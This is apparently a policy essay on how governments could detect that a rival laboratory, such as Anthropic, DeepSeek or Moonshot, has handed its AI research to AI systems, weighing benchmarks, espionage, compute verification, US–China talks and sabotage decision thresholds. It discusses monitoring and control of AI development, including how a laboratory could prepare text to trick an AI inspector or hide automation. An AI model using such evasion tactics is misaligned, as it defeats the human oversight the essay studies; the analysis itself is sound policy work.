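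### What benchmarks showed in 2026

Data from 2026 allow a rough test of one indicator, the best score in Epoch AI's table. Between February and August, the share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude led rose to 26%. The best score rose about six points over those six months, from 156.2 in early February to 162.5 in June, and no model had beaten that by early August. The existing trend would have produced a gain of seven points.

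An observer who relied on the index would have reported that AI progress was continuing as before, which was a fair description of the public frontier. The observer might also have concluded that AI was not yet doing much of the research at any leading company, which would have been wrong by Anthropic's account.

The result is different for Anthropic's models alone. In the same table, the company's best score rose by about 13 points a year from the end of February 2024 to the end of September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until 9 June 2026. The second rate is about 1.7 times the first, close to METR's later estimate of about twice. An outsider could therefore have found a hint of the acceleration by June from this free table, provided that they separated Anthropic from its competitors.

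The acceleration was only a hint of automation. Nearly five of the 15.6 points that Anthropic gained after September 2025 came in the 12 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. If the observer had stopped counting at the end of May, the rate would have been about 16 points a year, which is hard to distinguish from the earlier rate. Anthropic was also catching up. Its best model in September 2025 was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and a company that is behind can improve faster than the frontier by learning what others have worked out.

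The index as a whole was a poor way to detect a change at one company. OpenAI's models held the top score from December until June, so Anthropic could have accelerated considerably without raising it. The models released in the first half of the year also came partly from research done in 2025, when Claude led almost none of the work. Any effect of the summer's automation would appear in later models.

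The index may also have been right, and the automation up to August may have made little difference to capabilities. Claude might have led a quarter of the work without working on the part that limited progress. Six months of evidence from one company can't settle this, particularly when the company measured its own automation. Still, the episode shows that an outsider should not treat a steady public index as evidence that humans still lead the research.

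### Two Chinese laboratories

Outsiders can test the models released by DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), two of China's leading developers. Both companies' scores from Epoch AI rose quickly in the summer of 2026.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Gain | Gain expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, April: 151.0 | Kimi K3, July: 157.3 | 6.3 points in 87 days | 3.3 points |
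| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April: 149.2 | V4 Flash 0731, July: 154.4 | 5.1 points in 98 days | 3.8 points |

In both cases the two models' confidence intervals do not overlap, so the improvements are probably real. But the apparent acceleration depends on the starting date the analyst chooses. From July 2025 to July 2026, Moonshot gained about 17 points, somewhat more than the frontier's usual rate. DeepSeek gained about 8 points in the eight months from December 2025, or about 12 a year, which is slower than the frontier.

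Moonshot's release dates could also lead an analyst to overestimate how much the laboratory is speeding up. Kimi K2.6 came out 83 days after K2.5, K2.7 Code 53 days after that, and K3 another 34 days later. But K2.7 Code was a coding model and scored slightly below its predecessor on the index, so the shorter intervals partly reflect what Moonshot chose to release.

Either company could have made its gains without automated research. Its new models may simply be larger than the previous ones. Both laboratories also trail the leading American ones and can learn from them, legitimately or otherwise. Fist and colleagues want the US government to help companies resist "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. They estimate that Chinese models usually trail American ones by about eight months. V4 Flash fits that estimate, since an American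 model first beat its score nearly eight months earlier. For Kimi K3 the gap was a little over four months, though K3's confidence interval is wide enough to allow about seven.

Hiring data provides weaker evidence. Epoch AI's collection of Chinese job postings can show what skills the companies wanted. To find out whether a company had stopped hiring researchers, an analyst would have to keep collecting postings and compare them with the number of people who joined.

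Estimating internal inference by subtraction would be especially unreliable for Moonshot and DeepSeek. Both have released open-weight models, which customers can run on other companies' chips, so either company could use a large share of its own compute internally even if people did all the research. Outsiders also cannot learn from open weights about a better model that the company has not released.

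Staff statements may be harder to obtain in China than in the United States. AI Frontiers describes leading Chinese laboratories as much more difficult to infiltrate, partly because of their close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. American companies have freely disclosed a good deal that foreign analysts can use, including estimates of how much work their AI systems lead and how often people intervene. Comparable figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek would be more useful to an American analyst than another year of benchmark scores.

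The public evidence from 2026 indicates that Moonshot and, less clearly, DeepSeek were improving fast and had narrowed the gap with the best American models. It does not show how much of their research was automated or who chose the experiments. An analyst reporting on full automation at either company could say that the scores can be explained without it, but should give that judgement low confidence.

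## Ways to obtain the evidence

An analyst who wants better evidence than benchmark scores and job postings can read what companies and governments publish, ask an intelligence service to uncover what they keep secret, or rely on an agreement under which the rival discloses information or admits inspectors. These channels differ in how well they can show whether people or AI direct a laboratory's research, and in how much trouble they can cause. The entries below are rough judgements.

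| | Open sources | National intelligence | Agreed disclosure or inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reveal | What released models can do, and what companies choose to say about their own work | Possibly internal records of who makes the decisions | Whatever both sides agree to check |
| Speed | Days for a statement, months for a trend | Perhaps years to gain good access, then days | Perhaps years to negotiate and build, then regular reports |
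| Reliability | Good for released models, poor for internal use | Good if a source sees the real records, but the rival may have planted false ones | Potentially the best, but most of the technology is immature |
| Risk | Very little | The rival may take the spying for theft or for preparation of an attack | Inspectors may learn secrets, and undetected cheating gives false reassurance |

### Published evidence and disclosure laws

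When American AI companies release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what risks they found. Fist and colleagues took their evidence for a steeper trend in Anthropic's models from one of these cards, which an analyst in Beijing can also read.

The companies publish most of this evidence by choice. State and federal law requires them to disclose very little about how far they have automated their research. In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to collect related information privately from the leading AI developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, but it never finalised the rule.

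Three bills before Congress in August 2026 would fill part of the gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers explain publicly how they review risk assessments before using a model internally. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including whether internal use played a part. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require reports on internal models that can speed up AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would better protect employees who report security weaknesses, broken laws or dangers to the public.

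These bills would mainly help the US government understand its own country's companies. The Chinese government could read the published frameworks, but the confidential summaries and incident reports would go to the US government. A foreign analyst would gain more from the voluntary disclosures that Fist and colleagues recommend. These include how often people review or correct the AI on each type of task, how much compute goes to AI-designed and human-designed experiments, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. If companies reported these figures honestly over time, an analyst could come close to determining whether people still direct the research.

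Fist and colleagues would leave publication of these figures voluntary. They argue that companies in both countries probably know the general science already, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs its commercial concerns. But a company that publishes voluntarily can stop when the figures become alarming. Rivals would then have to work out whether it stopped because of automation or for another reason, such as a change of lawyer or a share sale. No outsider would have audited the earlier figures either.

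### What each country can see of the other

In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold suggests that China probably has the easier task. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and several more in allied European countries. That is a lot to monitor, but their poor security would help. Arnold calls it "shockingly lax", though he saw signs of improvement in 2025. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, and the leading ones must assist their government whenever it asks.

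One advantage for the United States is that Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly. American analysts can download these models, test them and study how they work, but they learn much less about how the companies made them. Chinese analysts can read Anthropic's published estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, but nobody outside the company can download Claude.

China is better placed than the United States to learn who directs its rival's research. American officials could know exactly how good the latest Kimi model is without knowing who chose the experiments behind it.

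State control could also make official disclosure easier in China. If the Chinese government wanted to declare how its laboratories used AI in research, it could probably order them to report within weeks, while the US government would need a new law or the companies' consent. But American officials would have less independent information to check the Chinese declaration against.

### National intelligence

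Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to detect dangerous projects through intelligence operations. In a passage that Arnold quotes, they refer to the "relative ease of (cyber) espionage and sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja make the claim more strongly, writing that lax security at most laboratories leaves their information "robustly accessible to well-resourced nations".

This description was believable for American laboratories in 2025. It is less convincing for Chinese ones, and neither text offers evidence about them. "Superintelligence Strategy" also lists surveilling rival AI projects among the wicked problems of deterrence, along with defining escalation thresholds. Surveillance can be difficult even where access is easy, because a spy who copied a laboratory's files might still be unable to tell from them whether its scientists had stopped making decisions.

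American intelligence has missed at least one important Chinese advance. A press report on DeepSeek-R1, quoted by AI Frontiers, suggested that the agencies had done some initial research but had not warned anyone of what the company had achieved. R1 would have been easier to detect than automated research, because DeepSeek was preparing a product for release.

The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank behind the August 2026 report by Fist and colleagues, proposes reorganising this work under a joint mission on Chinese technology. The mission would bring together the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications; the Central Intelligence Agency, which recruits human sources; and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which catches foreign spies. Their staff would work in one place, under common leadership and with shared computer systems. Specialists on Chinese technology,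 including those in the military and satellite-imagery agencies, would have access to all the raw reporting. A classified presidential memorandum would set up the mission, and the agencies would hire private AI experts to help interpret what they collected.

The mission's main product would be "indications and warning" analysis: watching continuously for known signs of a dangerous event and alerting leaders when they appear. Fist and colleagues want the analysis to cover imminent risks from Chinese AI development, evasion of American chip controls, and broken promises about managing risk.

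A joint mission makes sense because each piece of evidence is weak on its own. An electricity estimate means little until somebody compares it with a report from inside the company, and the person who receives that report may not know what an AI training run looks like. But with wider access, one disloyal analyst could reveal much more. The proposal also leaves open what analysts should treat as a warning. They would need a written definition of automated research before the mission could do much.

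The same report recommends that intelligence agencies develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", ways to track a rival's computing power without its help. This would give a government a figure to compare with the rival's declarations, and a source of evidence if talks failed. Such monitoring would be far better at estimating how many automated researchers the rival could run than at detecting whether the rival was running any.

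Even estimating China's advanced compute would be difficult. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of it would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. On that forecast, an observer who counted only legally sold chips inside China would miss about two-fifths of the total.

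The compute that China rents from foreign operators may be the easiest for Washington to monitor, because those operators have records of their customers and often depend on American suppliers. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If the rules work, China will have less compute, but a larger share of it will be in places that are harder for the United States to monitor.

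Fist and colleagues also want the agencies to help American companies keep foreign spies out, and to mislead those who get in. This would protect valuable research, but it would also leave Beijing knowing less about American laboratories. Under MAIM, each side has to see enough of the other to avoid attacking by mistake. Fist and colleagues do not advocate MAIM, but a government that adopted both it and their proposal would have to give Beijing some other way to check what those laboratories were doing.

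### When watching looks like stealing

Arnold objects to relying on spies because a rival cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. In his AI Frontiers commentary, he writes of "a fine line" between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get there first. Both often involve taking the same material. A record showing that an AI system chose a new training method would give the analyst evidence of automation, but it would probably also describe the method. The laboratory that lost the record would have no reason to believe that the thief wanted only the evidence of automation.

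Arnold adds that both sides would respond with more secrecy and more effort to catch spies, which would make the next attempt harder and riskier. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, and this tolerance supported nuclear deterrence, but botched missions sometimes nearly caused a dangerous escalation. He considers it an open question whether Washington and Beijing would accept espionage for the sake of stability.

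Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold only with their general point that any race to superintelligence would be dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI work, because spying is their job even when the stakes are low. So the suspicion Arnold describes would exist whatever the policy.

That is probably right about the amount of spying, but it doesn't answer the point about theft. Two states that already spy on each other's laboratories would be worse off if each intrusion might also be the start of a sabotage campaign. Hendrycks and Khoja even suggest that the hope of theft can help prevent war, because a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might attack preventively if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. On this view some theft is tolerable or even useful, though the company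 that paid for the research is unlikely to agree, and its government may not either.

A better reply would answer the analyst's question without revealing the research, and several proposed verification methods are meant to make this possible.

### What verification could establish

Verification of AI mostly means checking how another party uses its chips. Fist and colleagues describe four methods, and each would establish something different.

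The simplest tool is a power meter on a data centre. Its readings could suggest whether the data centre was running training or inference without exposing any code or data, though an operator might be able to disguise one as the other. Inspectors could protect the meters with enclosures that reveal tampering. Even a reliable reading would be more useful for enforcing a limit on large training runs than for detecting automated research, because automated research needs inference for the AI's reasoning and training for many of its experiments.

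Another method relies on the chips themselves. Some advanced chips can already produce hard-to-fake reports of certain facts about the code they are running. NVIDIA sells a version of this called Confidential Computing. Fist and colleagues want much stronger versions that could support claims about how an operator used its chips while keeping the details private. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention location verification, which would show where chips are.

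Such features could help inspectors account for a country's compute, but only for the chips they know about. Suppose a country declares 5,000 MW of AI data centres and inspectors account for 97% of its real total. The missing 3% would be about 155 MW, enough to run the 10,000 automated researchers whose power use came to between 15 and 120 MW. Their experiments might need far more.

Inspectors could also re-run a small sample of a data centre's jobs to see whether they matched what the operator had declared. As with tax audits, most of the deterrent comes from the operator not knowing which jobs will be checked. If inspectors re-ran 1% of the jobs at random and the operator had misdescribed 300 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A single misdescribed job would have a 99% chance of being missed, so inspectors would want to check the largest jobs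 more often. A match would prove only that the declared program ran, not who designed the experiment, because one designed by an AI can look exactly like one designed by a person.

The fourth method comes closest to establishing who is in charge. Both sides would agree on an AI system to act as inspector. It would read the sensitive records inside a laboratory, give the shortest useful answer, such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped. In principle, it could read a month of project records and judge whether people had changed the course of the work. The foreign government would learn the verdict without seeing the research. This would answer Arnold's objection.

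An AI inspector would also be difficult to trust. Fist and colleagues warn that the laboratory could prepare text designed to trick it, and they expect a constant contest between tricks and defences. The laboratory might also supply incomplete records, and each government would worry about who had trained the inspector. If the inspector reported only a verdict, officials who doubted it would have nothing to examine. This would matter a great deal if the verdict was "breached" and somebody was proposing sabotage. Fist and colleagues think a dependable system would need several methods whose results agreed.

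Outside evaluators can already gather some of this evidence. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff, which showed that evaluators can learn things a power meter can't record, including what researchers think the AI is contributing. They can also ask directly who chose the last ten experiments. But METR was there at the company's invitation, and its estimate still spanned a wide range.

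Fist and colleagues propose a more permanent arrangement, in which the American government would place staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, inside the leading companies to follow their main research projects and internal use of models. They want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, and an earlier plan from their institute would give it 184 staff. The American government would then know much more about American laboratories. But the Chinese government would have no particular reason to believe what CAISI told it, and DeepSeek seems unlikely to let American officials work in its offices. Evaluators from a country that both sides trusted might be more acceptable, if the two could agree on one.

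Little of this is ready for use between rival states, apart from occasional visits by evaluators and the limited features on existing chips. Hendrycks and Khoja saw "an early yet promising picture" in the research published by September 2025. Almost a year later, Fist and colleagues still described the field as in its infancy, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide by some optimistic counts. They say that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to accept large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

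To speed up development, Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists. It would fund research, offer prizes for working devices, coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre, and provide hardware for researchers to test and try to break. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions, but that is cheap by the AI industry's standards, so money need not be the main obstacle. Trust may be harder to obtain. Fist and colleagues concede that foreign governments might have less confidence in technology developed with American officials, but they think the need for speed outweighs this.

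### Whether threats can win inspection

"Superintelligence Strategy", as quoted by MIRI, claims that the threat of sabotage gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". With such measures, a state could decide whether to attack without relying on spies alone.

MIRI considers it circular to threaten a rival into admitting inspectors. A state can deter automated research only if it can detect it, so if detection requires inspectors, the state cannot make the threat that is supposed to get them in. The only alternative MIRI finds is to threaten other targets, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or things outside AI. It calls this apparently unprecedented and a form of blackmail that states would have reason to resist. Any access won this way would also need very careful checking, since a rival under threat might show inspectors only what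 it wanted them to see.

In response to David Abecassis's essay for MIRI, Hendrycks and Khoja address whether sabotage would harm a rival enough and how fast a recursion might go, but they don't answer the circularity objection. They do describe how deterrence could start with spying and sabotage, which each state can do alone, and later grow into international verification. They argue that states won't hurry to build verification without a strong reason, and that wanting to avoid sabotage would give them one.

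A state can press a rival to accept inspections before it has proof of automated research, because a credible suspicion may be enough to make both sides prefer inspections to continued guessing. It could also threaten to attack if the rival refuses inspection, since a refusal is easy to see. But that comes close to what MIRI describes, because the state might attack a harmless project whose owner only wanted to keep its secrets. The period before inspections began would also be the most dangerous, because governments would be making threats based on the poor evidence that inspections were meant to replace.

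Fist and colleagues suggest that governments should develop verification technology first and offer it to each other as a shared protection, without waiting for a threat to create the demand. In nuclear arms control, they point out, states often needed to be able to verify an agreement before they would enter into one. The approach would work only if both sides feared automated research enough to accept limits on their own automated research. In late 2026, official talks between them had barely reached that subject.

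### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry described two parts, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Trump administration calls the dialogue the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Beijing prefers the term "artificial intelligence" but said it respected the American wording.

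China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had already held a first exchange on AI at trade consultations earlier that month. Vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the exchange. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, gave the date of the next round as 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave only the month.

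The two governments had announced no rule on automated research before that round of talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that he had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the talks carried no commitment to slow AI development.

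In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 expected the November round of US-China AI talks to cover a common way of grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role for China and other countries in governing AI. It did not list automated research. Grading risks could still be a useful start, because the negotiators would have to agree on which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They might later consider whether a research process that no person is directing also amounts to one.

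The testing talks leave out models that a laboratory never intends to release. Bessent spoke of testing models before their release, and Gilad Abiri's Caixin article proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A laboratory could automate its research with an unreleased model, and rules that apply only at release would not cover it.

The incident channel was no better defined. The White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

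Some accidents in automated research might qualify as incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, one of the experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, includes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research among the possible incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Both describe something going wrong, so if a laboratory handed its research to AI and everything went smoothly, neither side would have an incident to report.

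When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

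Taken literally, Xi's principle would rule out research that AI systems direct by themselves. American negotiators could ask what he meant, and they would face the same question about American companies. Triolo told VOA that the incident channel would not work until both governments had domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, Washington might learn of an accident in an American laboratory too late to warn Beijing, or might learn of it from Beijing.

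## Judging ambiguous evidence

Suppose an analyst notices that a foreign laboratory has stopped hiring researchers and has tightened its customers' usage limits even though it keeps opening data centres. Either change could be a result of full automation or have an innocent explanation. The analyst's government wants to know how likely it is that the laboratory has automated its research, and whether to do anything about it.

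### How two weak signs combine

The analyst needs a prior, which is the estimated probability of full automation before seeing either sign. As an illustration, suppose the prior is 5% and each sign would appear at 40% of laboratories that had fully automated and 10% of those that had not. Each sign is then four times as likely under full automation.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 laboratories have automated their AI research, and 20 of those 50 have stopped hiring. Of the 950 that have not automated, 95 have also stopped hiring. So of the 115 laboratories with a hiring freeze, 20 have automated, or about 17%. A hiring freeze is a fairly good sign of automation, but most laboratories with one have not automated, because laboratories that have not automated are so much more common overall.

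The second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that once we know whether a laboratory has automated, knowing about its hiring freeze doesn't help us predict its usage limits. Both signs would then appear at 8 automated laboratories and about 9.5 others, which raises the probability to about 46%. The calculation is quicker in odds: 1/19 × 4 × 4 = 16/19.

But growing compute might explain both signs. A company preparing a huge training run could freeze hiring to pay for chips and tighten its customers' limits to free up more of them. A laboratory that showed the first sign would then probably show the second, whether or not it had automated its research. If 95% of automated laboratories with a hiring freeze also had tighter limits, as did 90% of non-automated laboratories with a freeze, seeing the tighter limits would raise the probability of automation only from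 17% to 18%.

Two signs that a laboratory has automated its research may share another cause, such as a large training run. To check, an analyst can assume that the laboratory has not automated and ask whether the first sign would still make the second more likely. If it would, a different kind of evidence is more useful than another sign of the same kind. For example, a large training run would not explain a researcher's statement that nobody on her team has chosen an experiment for months.

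Failing to find a sign is also evidence. If the analyst looked for a third independent sign, with the same 40% and 10% rates, and did not find it, the probability of automation would fall from 46% to about 36%. An analyst who records only the signs that turn up will overestimate that probability.

The calculation's biggest weakness is its inputs. No laboratory is known to have fully automated its research, so nobody can measure how often a hiring freeze accompanies full automation. If a cautious analyst thought the prior might be anywhere from 2% to 10%, and that each sign might be two to six times as likely with full automation as without it, two independent signs would give a probability between 8% and 80%. A minister who hears only "46%" will greatly overestimate how much the analyst knows.

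### When a probability justifies action

Let *p* be the probability that the rival has automated its research, *q* the chance that sabotage works, *L* the loss that successful sabotage would avert, and *C* the loss that attempting sabotage would cause. Sabotage is worth attempting if *pqL* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/(*qL*).

If *L* is ten times *C* and sabotage works half the time, the threshold is 20%. One sign gives a probability of 17%, just below the threshold. Two signs give 46% if they are independent, but only 18% if they have the same cause. Two analysts who agreed on every other fact could therefore give opposite advice because they disagreed about why the laboratory had stopped hiring.

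The prior matters just as much. If it had been 6% instead of 5%, the first sign alone would have been enough, and nobody can estimate the prior that precisely. The stakes can also matter more than the evidence. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to lead to its own subjugation might put *L* at 100 times *C*. Its threshold would be 2%, so it would attack before seeing any signs. A government that expects nuclear retaliation might put *C* at more than half of *L*, so it would never attack, even if it were certain that its rival had automated AI research.

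If the probability that the laboratory is automated is 46%, it is still more likely that people direct it. The formula treats a mistaken attack as no worse than a justified one, which is hard to believe when the victim has nuclear weapons and can show the world that it was doing ordinary research. If a mistaken attack were three times as bad as a justified one, the threshold for attacking would rise from 20% to about 43%.

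The formula also leaves out choices other than attacking and doing nothing. The most important is to wait for better evidence. Suppose the probability is 46% and a conclusive report will arrive in a month. Attacking now is worth about 1.3*C* on the figures above. A government that waits will attack only if the report confirms its suspicion, so it avoids a mistaken attack. Waiting is better as long as sabotage would still have at least a 38% chance of working after the month, down from 50% now. A less reliable report would justify a shorter wait. How quickly the chance falls depends on how fast the research is moving.

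The observing side could also ask the rival directly. The rival may lie, but if asked about a specific hiring freeze or data centre, it can offer an explanation that the analyst can check. Asking reveals what the analyst has noticed, which may help the rival hide it next time, but that harm is usually small compared with the harm of a mistaken attack.

A third option is to make the rival's success less harmful. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop better defences against the rival's AI-enabled weapons, which would reduce *L*. If these defences halved *L*, the threshold in the example would double to 40%, and the government could tolerate more doubt.

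Finally, the escalation ladder includes less costly kinds of sabotage. Suppose a minor covert operation costs a tenth as much as the attack in the example but has only a 20% chance of working. It is justified once the probability that the rival has automated its research reaches 5%, which is only slightly above the prior. Very weak evidence is therefore enough to make deniable sabotage of this kind tempting, and much of it would hit laboratories that have automated nothing.

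### False alarms, missed signs and the spiral

Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary of August 2025 describes how a false alarm or a missed sign could end in disaster. A state that acts on a false alarm sabotages harmless work, perhaps automatically, and the victim may retaliate. If spies miss a powerful new model design, the rival could get superintelligence first without anyone having tried to stop it. Reducing one risk usually increases the other, because a government that acts on weaker evidence will miss less but attack more harmless projects.

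Arnold also describes a spiral. A state expects its rival to attack if the rival believes the state is close to superintelligence, so the state decides to attack first. The rival can reason the same way, and each knows that the other can.

The formula can include this fear. Let *r* be the chance that the rival will attack first, and *D* the harm that the state could avoid by attacking before the rival does. Attacking is then worthwhile if *pqL* + *rD* is greater than *C*. If *D* is twice *C*, a 25% chance of being attacked lowers the threshold for *p* from 20% to 10%. A 50% chance lowers it to zero, so the state has reason to attack even if it is sure that the rival has not automated any of its AI research.

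*D* may be small, though, which would weaken the spiral. A nuclear first strike can destroy the missiles that the other side would have fired, but wrecking a rival's AI data centres leaves its missiles and most of its hackers in place, so the attacker is not much safer from retaliation. *D* would grow if states came to rely on AI to carry out their cyberattacks, which is plausible given how good the models have become at breaking into computers. But Mazarr points out that whoever reached superintelligence before being hit could then block the other side's attack. A state or laboratory that expected sabotage might therefore automate its AI research sooner and with less care.

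Leaders would also have to choose war. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. He thinks China's leaders might have no interest in attacking American AI projects and might prefer to let the Americans succeed first, then steal the results and put them to better use. This makes an automatic spiral unlikely, but a leader could still deliberately choose war because of a false alarm. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about a rival's progress than on how fast the rival is really moving.

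Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race for escalation, not MAIM, arguing that rational states that do not cooperate would escalate anyway. In their view, MAIM makes the competition more orderly by tying sabotage to specific national interests and discouraging states from fortifying their data centres in ways that would alarm others. Hendrycks and colleagues had already denied calling for attacks, comparing their paper to Cold War writing about MAD, which analysed nuclear war without advocating it.

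The race creates the uncertainty, but policy affects *r*. When two states threaten to sabotage each other under conditions that neither can observe well, each has more reason to expect an attack. But the escalation ladder limits the harm from a mistaken first attack by keeping that attack small. MAIM might therefore lead to more attacks but milder ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default but says their stability is very uncertain. It says that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and the means to sabotage them.

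Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, proposes in the RAND collection to shorten the period of uncertainty by developing AI quickly and fairly openly, with published evaluations and visible computing capacity. She thinks the most dangerous time is before advanced AI arrives, when states cannot judge each other's capabilities or intentions, and she compares it to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Miles Brundage objects in the same collection that haste makes developers cut corners on safety. Kreps also has to assume the openness her proposal depends on. Even with that openness, published evaluations would show a rival what a model can do, but not whether people or AI systems run the laboratory.

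### Deception in both directions

The discussion so far assumes that rivals aren't manipulating the signs of automation. A company may overstate its automation to impress investors, and a state may hide automation to avoid sabotage or fake it to look strong.

An analyst can weigh a company's claim to have automated its research by asking how likely the company would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a company that had automated its research would say so 80% of the time, and one that only hoped to would say so 40% of the time. A company is then twice as likely to make the claim if it is true, so the claim would raise a prior estimate of 5% to about 10%. Where the claim appears also matters, because a company that exaggerates in a share filing risks lawsuits, while a chief executive who boasts in an interview risks little. Anthropic's statement in its filing that it "may imminently meet"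 its acceleration threshold therefore deserves more weight than the same words in a podcast, though "may" means the statement could be true even if the threshold is never met.

Under MAIM, a government has a strong reason to play down its progress and little reason to exaggerate it. Arnold thinks disinformation that understates a state's progress might be especially effective if advanced AI helped design it. He adds that it would destabilise MAIM, especially if the rival recognised it as false. A state might still feign automation if it felt safe from attack and wanted concessions in a negotiation. A government's public boast is therefore hard to interpret, because either the boast is true or the government is not very afraid of sabotage.

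Silence is always weak evidence that a rival is hiding automation, though analysts who expect deception can easily treat it as proof. Suppose a sign appears by chance at 10% of laboratories that have not automated. If a rival hid the sign perfectly after automating, we would be certain not to see it, compared with a 90% chance of not seeing it if the rival had not automated. That likelihood ratio of 1.1 would raise a 5% prior probability of automation to only 5.5%.

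### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

On 24 August 1949, CIA analysts reported that the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. The CIA historian Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the analysts had begun in 1946 with a range of 1950 to 1953, and that their further work narrowed the estimate but moved it further from the actual date.

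Analysts had very little direct evidence about the Soviet bomb program, so they reasoned from how much uranium the Soviet Union had and how long the Americans had taken to build a bomb. Prewar geological surveys suggested that Soviet uranium ore was scarce and poor. Then a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal, and no other use could account for so much of it. The source later provided shipping papers for three rail cars bound for a Soviet uranium plant.

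This was an excellent sign, far better than a hiring freeze. The analysts understood that it pointed to two large reactors, but they concluded that the Soviet Union had too little ore to supply them. They did not know that it was already mining usable deposits in the Urals. They trusted a shaky estimate of a scarce resource over good evidence of how the rival was using it. An American analyst who was sure that China lacked the chips for automated research could make the same mistake, especially because much of China's compute may be rented abroad or smuggled.

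The analysts also gave policymakers two dates for the first Soviet bomb. Director of Central Intelligence Roscoe Hillenkoetter's July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most probable. After the Soviet test in August 1949, Hillenkoetter told Congress that he had been wrong by only a few months, but that was true only of the earlier date. A warning with both an early and a late date is difficult to act on or prove wrong.

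The detection went much better than the forecast. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. According to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, this was the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, so the Americans had no reason to take a single alert very seriously and did not treat this one as proof. They sent up more planes and asked the British to do the same. The Los Alamos laboratory analysed one of the samples separately, and the navy found debris in rainwater it had collected itself. The rainwater and the British flights were especially valuable because a fault in the first plane's filters could not have affected them.

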